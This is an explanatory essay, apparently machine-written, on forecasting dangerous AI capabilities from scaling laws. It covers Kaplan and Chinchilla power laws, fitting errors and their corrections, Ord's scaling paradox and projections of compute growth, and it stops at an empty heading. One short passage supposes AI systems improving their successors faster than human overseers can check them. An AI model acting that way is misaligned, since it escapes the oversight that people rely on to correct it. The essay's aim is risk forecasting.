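# Using scaling laws to estimate how soon dangerous AI capabilities could arrive

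## What scaling laws say and what the claim is

Scaling laws are empirical relationships between a language model's prediction error and its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used to train it. Developers use them to predict how good a large model will be before paying to train it. Forecasters also use them to estimate when AI systems could gain abilities that cause large-scale harm. Some critics think that forecasters who look only at these laws place dangerous systems too far in the future. Others think prediction error is too loosely related to dangerous abilities to support any estimate of when they will arrive.

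### Training a language model

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure of error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives "I really like" and returns a probability for every token that could come next. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.1, the error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. With a probability of 0.2 the error would be about 1.6, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero.

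The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these errors over text that the developer kept out of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely tokens.

The model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the right tokens more probable. The model's size, $N$, is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to count it. Each parameter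 takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model predicts, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations as predicting. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took roughly $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, which implies about 300 billion training tokens.

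All of this is pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is everything the developer does to the base model afterwards. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the successful attempts. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, puts even more weight on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks most other methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

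A finished model also uses compute every time it answers. This inference compute is about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, so a model that reasons for ten thousand tokens before answering uses about a hundred times as much as one that reasons for a hundred. The loss in a scaling law is that of the base model, so it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning or of long reasoning at the time of use.

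### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying an input by some factor always multiplies the output by some other fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. For language models the usual form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{X^{\alpha}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $X$ is the input (parameters, tokens or compute), and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. $E$ is the irreducible loss. People who write "I really like" go on to "chocolate", "coffee" or "your sister", and no predictor can know which, so some error remains however large the model. The rest, $A/X^{\alpha}$, is the reducible error, and each tenfold increase in $X$ multiplies it by the same fraction, $10^{-\alpha}$.

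Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, with model size well chosen for each compute budget. Their fit had no separate term for irreducible loss, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89% of its original value, a hundred times reduces it to 79%, and a thousand times to 71%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and the trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

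Scaling "laws" are observed patterns, and researchers have no agreed explanation for them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists why loss falls as a power law among the open questions. A forecaster who extends the curve is assuming that the pattern will continue.

Developers soon benefited from trusting the scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues advised them to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to that advice. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and performed about as well as the curve predicted. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. A company that can predict the result of a larger run can treat the run as an investment. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, described OpenAI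 as making that bet while its richer rivals held back. The essay raised the question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race and called it unlikely, but a note added to that passage in 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, now calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

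### Why anyone wants a date

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are expert cyberattack, help with making biological weapons, and automated AI research. The last is dangerous for a less direct reason: AI systems that improve their successors could outrun the people who are supposed to check them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers must avoid this kind of self-improvement without human oversight. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who co-led the 2020 work, now chief science officer at Anthropic.)

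Defences against such abilities take time to build. Software owners have to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with a capable model can exploit them. Evaluators need a working test for bioweapons assistance before a model can provide it, and legislatures often need years to write a rule and staff the office that enforces it. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor models has reached a set milestone. Choosing a sensible limit requires some idea of which abilities models would have beyond it.

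If an estimate of when a dangerous capability will arrive is too late, the defence won't be ready in time. People who act on an estimate that is too early spend money on a threat that has not come, and they listen less the next time. Most of those who prepare defences would rather risk acting too early, but a forecaster who deliberately picks an earlier date for that reason is no longer reporting when they expect the capability to arrive.

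### The claim

The claim under test concerns the narrow reading of scaling laws, in which a forecast extrapolates pretraining loss or model size alone and holds everything else at today's level. The argument against this reading is that what an AI system can do depends on several things besides the size of the training run, and those are improving too. A forecast that holds them fixed will therefore underrate future systems and predict that each dangerous capability will arrive later than it actually will. Supporters of this argument point to four omissions.

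(a) Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation developers need to reach the same loss. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods since some base year. One researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, believes that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Extrapolating loss against physical compute leaves out future savings, whereas extrapolating loss against calendar date assumes that savings will continue at their past pace, and errs only if that pace changes. It can change a good deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of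 OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

(b) *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an intuition for why small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. A model first learns easy patterns, such as spelling and common phrases, and its loss falls quickly. The patterns that remain are rare and hard to learn. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference. Keeping track of who is dead in a story, or of whether ice cream in a freezer melts, lowers the average even less.

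*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows arithmetically how a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. It considers a task of many steps in which a single mistake means failure. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of having made no mistakes falls to one half after $H = \ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises $H$ from 69 steps to 693. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs them. The paper's experiments show that the first assumption fails for real models, which make more errors when their context contains their earlier errors.

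(c) Post-training and inference compute can improve capabilities with little change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a forecaster tracking only loss would have missed the gain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the rate of such gains for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, their ECI scores still rise about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

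(d) If AI models do part of the work of improving AI models, each improvement helps produce the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three effects: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the first effect has proved much stronger than expected. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computers to run experiments on, and a shortage of computers could hold back progress however much labour there is.

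All four push the date in the same direction, which makes the claim appealing. They also overlap, because research done by AI produces better algorithms and better post-training. A forecaster who adds the effect of that research to a trend that already includes it counts the same progress twice.

### The opposing case

The narrow reading also leaves out reasons progress might slow. It assumes that inputs will keep growing, but they may run short. Each equal step down the curve takes ten times as many resources as the last, including chips, electricity, money and, at some point, human-written text. The power law already includes diminishing returns, so they are not an extra objection, but they do make progress fragile. Loss falls at a steady pace only while compute grows exponentially, and if that growth falters, improvement slows soon after.

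A related doubt comes from Sutskever, who expects the years from 2026 onward to be another age of research, in which larger runs are no longer the main source of progress. The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this view, that pretraining has stalled. They do not show how long loss can keep falling. Because OpenAI plotted them against dates rather than compute, they also do not show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger runs.

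A deeper objection is that lower loss need not bring the ability in question. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall while the model still mispredicts the few tokens that decide a hard problem. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, offers a proof that low perplexity can accompany wrong predictions, and warns against blindly trusting perplexity to choose between models. This objection rests on the same fact as the argument about rare, hard tokens in (b). If the decisive tokens barely move the average, a small fall in loss may come with a large gain in ability or with no such gain.

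No one has had a table that shows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted numerically where GPT-3's new skills would appear, and its author knew of no one who had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point about OpenAI's loss chart in 2026.

MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI smarter than people, bases its position on this gap. In *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, it argues that the quantities in scaling laws give no practically important information about what a system can do. It considers attempts to tie a level of compute to "human-level intelligence" almost pure speculation, and says that drawing them on the same chart as a measured trend makes them look better supported than they are. MIRI still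 would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived within two to five years, and would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. As an example of how wrong a forecast can be, it cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped build a working aeroplane two years later. MIRI concludes that policymakers who want to intervene must act before anyone can be sure how much time is left.

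MIRI's objection applies equally to the corrected forecast and the narrow one, since both have to infer ability from loss. It is strongest against that step and much weaker against the earlier ones, predicting how much compute developers will buy and what loss it will yield, because compute and loss can both be measured. So it makes sense to give each step its own margin of error.

### The steps of the estimate

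1. Calculate the loss that a training run of a given size will reach.
2. Project how much compute and data developers will have in each coming year, given limits on money, power and text.
3. Convert physical compute into effective compute, to allow for better algorithms and data.
4. Translate the projected loss into ability, measured by an index such as the ECI or by a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate).
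5. Add the gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at the time of use.
6. Test the projection against the loss curves of 2022 to 2026.
7. Choose a dangerous capability, set the level of ability it requires, and read off a range of dates.
8. Adjust that range for AI that speeds up AI research.

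## Calculating the loss a training run will reach

Researchers predict the loss of a large training run before it happens by training many small models, fitting a curve to their losses and extrapolating the curve to the larger run. Most of the curves now in use come from two studies. Their results led to different recommendations for how developers should use extra compute, and much of the disagreement came from details of method.

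### Three power laws from OpenAI

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run made 250,000 updates on about half a million tokens each, or 130 billion tokens in total, so the model went through even the largest dataset more than five times. They then measured how the loss fell as one input grew while the others were large enough not to limit the model's performance.

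| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling the input | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | about 1,000,000-fold |

The compute law assumes that the developer splits each compute budget between model size and text in the best way. Kaplan and colleagues recommended a split that favours size, even though text has the higher exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that larger models are more sample-efficient, so they reach a given loss on less text. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed the advice would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The number of updates would hardly rise (it grows as $C^{0.03}$), because the extra text could go into larger batches. Training would stop well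 before the model had learned everything it could.

The exponents carry over to new settings better than the other constants do. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell in step with the loss on the original corpus, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. The absolute level depends on the vocabulary and on how the tokeniser splits text, so a forecaster can compare two developers' losses only if both used the same tokeniser and test text.

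### Chinchilla

In 2022 a team at DeepMind asked which combination of size and text gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted, at 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$.
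- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A bigger model gets less text for the same money, so loss plotted against size forms a valley. They fitted a parabola to find the bottom, and the best size grew as $C^{0.49}$.
- They fitted one formula to all the final losses. It implied that the best size grows as $C^{0.46}$.

The formula is the one most forecasters now use:

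$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term is the error that remains because the model has a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error that remains because it trained on a limited amount of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the model to a telescope, with size as the aperture and training as the exposure time. Increasing either one resolves finer detail, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, with some loss of efficiency.

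All three methods implied that model size and training text should increase in about equal proportion. The first two gave a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 205 billion tokens, and a trillion-parameter model needs about 21 trillion.

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates implied that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score on this test to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that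 mark more than a year early.

Chinchilla clearly supports the objection to the narrow reading, at least where that reading tracks size. Ranking models by parameter count would have put Chinchilla far below Gopher, which it outperformed. The improvement required no extra training compute, so extrapolating compute along the old curve would also have missed it.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the loss improves as the rate falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, planned for 130 billion tokens, for all their models. After 10 billion tokens of such a schedule, a model still has a high learning rate, and its loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had ended there. This made fairly large models trained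 briefly on small compute budgets look worse than they were, so the estimated best size for those budgets was too small. This error shrank on larger budgets, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, now calls this a bug in the original law, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. It can't be the whole explanation, because later experiments reproduced Chinchilla's result without carefully lowering the learning rate.

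Scale also mattered, since many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size follows a slightly curved line as compute increases, so extending a straight line fitted to small models overestimates the best size for larger training runs.

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) discusses the explanation that later researchers mostly favour, that the two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that gives each vocabulary entry its own list of numbers. This hardly changes the count for a large model but greatly reduces it for a small one. One of their small models had two layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, which gives it 6.4 million embedding parameters and only 0.4 million others. In their largest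 shape, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, embeddings are about 5% of the total. The large model is 3,750 times the size of the small one by Kaplan's count, but only about 225 times the size with embeddings included. Leaving embeddings out therefore exaggerates the differences in size between small models and makes the best model size appear to climb more steeply with compute.

### A worked calculation

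Chinchilla's own run makes a good example, with $N = 70$ billion and $D = 1.4$ trillion. The compute is $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12})$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. With the published constants,

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

The same sum for Gopher gives $1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 \approx 1.99$. The middle term is small because Gopher is large, so most of its reducible loss came from training on too little text.

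The next step is to ask how much compute would halve the reducible part, which for Chinchilla is about 0.25. If a developer always chooses the best split, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute with exponent

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.62} \approx 0.154$$

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the general rule that halving takes $2^{1/\text{exponent}}$ times the resource. Here that is $2^{6.5}$, or about 91. A run of roughly $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations would bring the loss to about 1.81.

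Those constants have turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data for 240 of the original runs from a published chart. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these points gave $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

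They found two causes. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team has confirmed this. The early stopping also explained some suspiciously narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs when the team had fewer than 500. Second, the published version had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

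| Constants | $E$ | Size term | Text term | Loss | Compute to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 91-fold |
| Published, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 88-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 49-fold |

The predicted loss for Chinchilla is nearly the same with all three sets of constants. All three were fitted to the same group of training runs, and although the largest model in that group had only about 16 billion parameters, the curves are still close together at Chinchilla's 70 billion. The predictions for much larger runs differ considerably. With the corrected constants, the reducible loss shrinks faster, but there is less of it to remove. With the published constants, the predicted loss at 91 times the compute is 1.81. This is just below the corrected irreducible loss,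 so under the corrected fit no amount of compute would reach it, although the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03 and its exact level is uncertain. Whether the correction makes the estimated arrival of advanced systems earlier or later depends on whether ability tracks the absolute loss or the share of reducible loss that remains.

Correcting the constants brought the three methods into closer agreement on how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20, and the best model for Chinchilla's budget has 73 billion parameters, almost exactly the size that Hoffmann and colleagues chose.

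### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these laws are much less impressive than their reputation. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the exponent of 0.050 for compute, which means that halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, the millionfold increase in the first table. If accuracy is one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable when the resources it needs grow anything like that fast. Yet the systems built this way improved enormously, which Ord explains by saying that companies had a great deal of room to spend more. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and companies could afford it because the possible rewards were so large.

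Ord's arithmetic is right for Kaplan's curve, but that curve has no floor below which loss cannot fall. With a floor of 1.69 or 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94, and halving the part above the floor takes 50 to 90 times as much compute. Ord also notes that Chinchilla's losses bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling. A power law with a floor bends the same way, so the bend may reflect the unpredictability of text and be only weak evidence about the models.

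Neither loss nor its logarithm measures how useful a model is, and a change of units can make the same progress look tiny or enormous. The millionfold increase in Kaplan's data lowered the loss from about 6 to 3, which is a fall in perplexity from about 400 to 20. A model with loss $L$ gives an actual passage of 100 tokens a probability of $e^{-100L}$, so lowering the loss by 0.1 multiplies that probability by 22,000. Perplexity and passage probability are other ways of expressing the loss, and they don't measure what a person could do with the model either.

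Ord agrees that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West suggested that the value of AI systems might be rising exponentially along with their cost, citing OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both tripled each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy. Neither had a direct measurement of how a model's value changes with its ability, which would settle the question. Ord takes no position on whether the pretraining laws will keep holding, but expects the boost to AI progress from extra compute to become about half as important as it has been since 2020, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027 onwards.

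A millionfold increase in compute also takes less time than it might seem. Ord's essay quotes estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed to a third each year. A millionfold increase takes ten years at the first rate alone, and five and a half with both. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) makes the related argument that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, and that the practical burden depends on how efficiently developers can carry it out as well as on the exponent. A forecaster who takes Ord's exponent as proof that progress must soon stop assumes that efficiency will stay at today's level, which is one of the mistakes critics find in the narrow reading.

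### Training past the optimum

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget. It doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which can be much larger than the training cost if the model is popular. Developers therefore often overtrain, meaning they train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to *scaling laws*, a set of technical notes.

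Under the corrected formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.02. Its training takes $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A compute-optimal model could match that loss with about a sixth of the training compute, but it would have 34 billion parameters and use more than four times as much compute per token to run. The smaller model uses less compute for training and use combined once it has processed more than about 12 trillion tokens for its users.

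This can mislead a forecaster who estimates a model's quality from its size. If they applied the 20-to-1 rule to the same 8-billion-parameter model, they would assume 160 billion tokens, predict a loss of 2.16, and underestimate the training compute by a factor of a hundred. Small, cheap models would then seem less capable than they are, and widely available AI would seem further behind the frontier than it is. The formula is also less reliable here because, according to the notes, simply adding a size term to a text term starts to fail for heavily overtrained models.

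Both rules need adjusting once developers run out of new text and have to repeat it. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model size keeps growing with compute when the corpus is fixed.

### Why the curve might be a power law

A forecaster would trust the curve further if there were a reason for its shape. Zhao and Ren describe two mechanisms, one of which is geometric. Suppose the possible inputs to a model fill a space of $d$ dimensions, and the model approximates the right answer by dividing that space into $K$ cells and fitting something simple in each. The width of each cell is then proportional to $K^{-1/d}$. If the right answer changes smoothly, the error in a cell shrinks with its width. More parameters allow more cells, so the error falls as a power of model size, with a small exponent when the space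 has many dimensions. In the simplest version, twenty dimensions would give an exponent of 0.05.

The other mechanism concerns rare patterns. Suppose the patterns in text are ranked from common to rare, and the pattern of rank $r$ appears with a frequency proportional to $r^{-z}$ and adds $r^{-w}$ to the loss until the model learns it. After $D$ tokens, the model has probably seen every pattern up to about rank $D^{1/z}$. The rarer patterns together contribute a remaining loss proportional to $D^{-(w-1)/z}$, a power law in the amount of text. This calculation assumes that a model learns a pattern the first time it sees it, which is optimistic.

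Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains loss through the network's internal structure. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The part of the loss caused by this interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. Extra layers reduce the loss mainly by averaging out one another's errors.

More than one of these accounts may be true, and they give a forecaster some idea of when the curve could change. In the account based on rare patterns, the exponent depends on the text, so a corpus with more code or mathematics could have a different one. If the list of patterns is finite, the loss eventually falls faster than a power law as the model learns the last of them. In the geometric account, a better architecture can raise the exponent by reusing parameters more effectively. None of these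 accounts yet lets anyone calculate a real model's exponent from first principles. The technical notes describe an attempt by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) to derive the data exponent from statistics of the text, but those statistics are hard to estimate.

### How far a fit extends

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that researchers vary every part of the procedure, including the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method. Each choice can change the conclusion. For example, better data seems to lower the best number of tokens per parameter.

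Even after the runs and the equation have been chosen, the constants are hard to estimate precisely. The usual procedure starts the fitting program from 4,500 different initial guesses and keeps the best result. Quite different sets of constants can describe the same data about equally well, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses as the Rashomon effect. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the standard error on $B$ is more than half of $B$. The parabola method avoids fitting all five constants, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that it has systematic biases of its own, and warns about cases where the exponents for size and text are unequal.

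Errors of this kind matter little within the range of the data but more beyond it. The published and corrected Chinchilla constants give predictions about 0.04 apart for Chinchilla itself, which already lies outside that range. For a compute-optimal run a hundred times larger, one set gives a loss of 1.81 and the other 1.89, a gap twice as large. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the losses of larger runs left out of the fit. The formula described the dataset well when fitted to all the runs, but its predictions for the left-out runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

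Several researchers have tried to improve on the formula. Chinchilla's version adds the effects of size and text separately. Kaplan and colleagues had combined them inside a single bracket, so that the benefit of more text depended on the size of the model:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

*Skaling* (2026) combines this interaction with Chinchilla's exponents. In one comparison that fitted both formulas to only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and text amounts, the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant runs was about six times that of the combined formula. When both were fitted to the full grid, their errors on those runs were nearly equal. Although the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation across the full grid, its errors were still three times as large on the distant runs as on those inside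 the range.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) allows the curve to bend, so its exponent can change. On the tasks in the paper, this formula extrapolates considerably better than the older ones. It can also describe cases where more training makes a model worse, but it has many more constants to estimate. A bend that lies wholly beyond the largest run doesn't affect the data, so a forecaster using this formula still has to assume there isn't one.

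The best check on a predicted loss is to hide the largest runs, fit the curve to the rest and measure the error on the hidden runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, makes this easier for outsiders because it collects the losses of 485 published models and fits more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. A forecaster who finds an error of 0.02 when predicting ten times beyond the fitted range should expect a larger one at a hundred times. Zhao and Ren show that, for a given uncertainty in the exponent, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the reducible loss grows with each further factor of ten. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 5% after a hundredfold extrapolation and by 12% after a hundred-thousandfold one. Both errors are smaller than the uncertainty about the floor, which for the corrected Chinchilla fit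 is a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

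## Projecting compute, money, power and data

To use the loss formula for a future year, a forecaster needs to know how much compute and text developers will have by then. Forecasters usually measure how fast each input has been growing, extend the trend, and look for anything that could stop it.

### How fast training compute is growing

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The estimate's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year.

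The compute used in a training run equals the amount spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. It also equals the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run, so we can break down growth in compute either way.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per run | 3.5× | not given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66 |
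| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |

The two money factors multiply to 5.2, close to the measured total. The three machine factors come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of models since 2018. They multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because some models lack data for one or more factors. Performance per dollar has grown the least steadily of the five factors. Epoch found that it barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

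The fivefold rate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because closed developers have revealed little about their compute since early 2025. The largest run Epoch knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after training it with about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If bigger runs have gone unreported, a forecast that starts from Grok 4 will be too late. Spending data give some reason to think the forecast could instead be too early. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch's database and finds a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or only a doubling each year. That growth estimate is probably too low, because it depends heavily on the starting point and omits any run whose cost nobody could estimate.

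### A thousandfold increase

If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a thousandfold increase takes $\ln(1000)/\ln(g)$ years. At the current rate of fivefold a year, that is $6.91/1.61$, or 4.3 years. Half the current rate could mean 2.5-fold a year, or half as many doublings a year, which is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$-fold. The dates below count a thousandfold increase from Grok 4, so they show when a training run of $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations would arrive.

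| Growth per year | Assumption | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Top of Epoch's interval | 3.9 | mid-2029 |
| 5× | Current trend | 4.3 | late 2029 |
| 4× | Bottom of the interval | 5.0 | mid-2030 |
| 2.5× | Half the yearly multiple | 7.5 | early 2033 |
| 2.2× | Half as many doublings | 8.6 | early 2034 |
| 1.5× | Flat spending, better chips | 17 | late 2042 |

The 2.5-fold row is realistic because it matches the rate at which the world's new AI computing capacity has grown since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A thousandfold increase in training compute would leave 29% of the reducible loss with the corrected Chinchilla constants, or 35% with the published ones.

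### The trend that was supposed to end in 2025

In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing almost twelvefold a year. Some people extrapolated this trend and calculated that a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. They concluded that the trend had to break before then, and that an AI winter (a long period of little funding and progress) would follow unless someone built human-level AI first.

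As predicted, the trend OpenAI reported did not last. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Over seven years, that rate multiplies compute by about 32,000, whereas OpenAI's would have multiplied it by 27 million. One cause of the overestimate was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system at the top of OpenAI's chart. Epoch AI leaves it out because most of its compute went into simulating games. Including it makes growth look faster before its release and slower afterwards.

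The predicted AI winter did not happen. Compute grew slowly enough for companies to keep paying for it, and Chinchilla showed that they could get more out of it than Kaplan's curves implied. The people who forecast a halt overestimated how fast compute would grow, but still predicted late dates for advanced AI because they assumed progress would stop when the trend ended. The fivefold growth rate cannot last long either, and a forecaster could wrongly conclude that progress will stop when it ends.

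### What a thousandfold run would need

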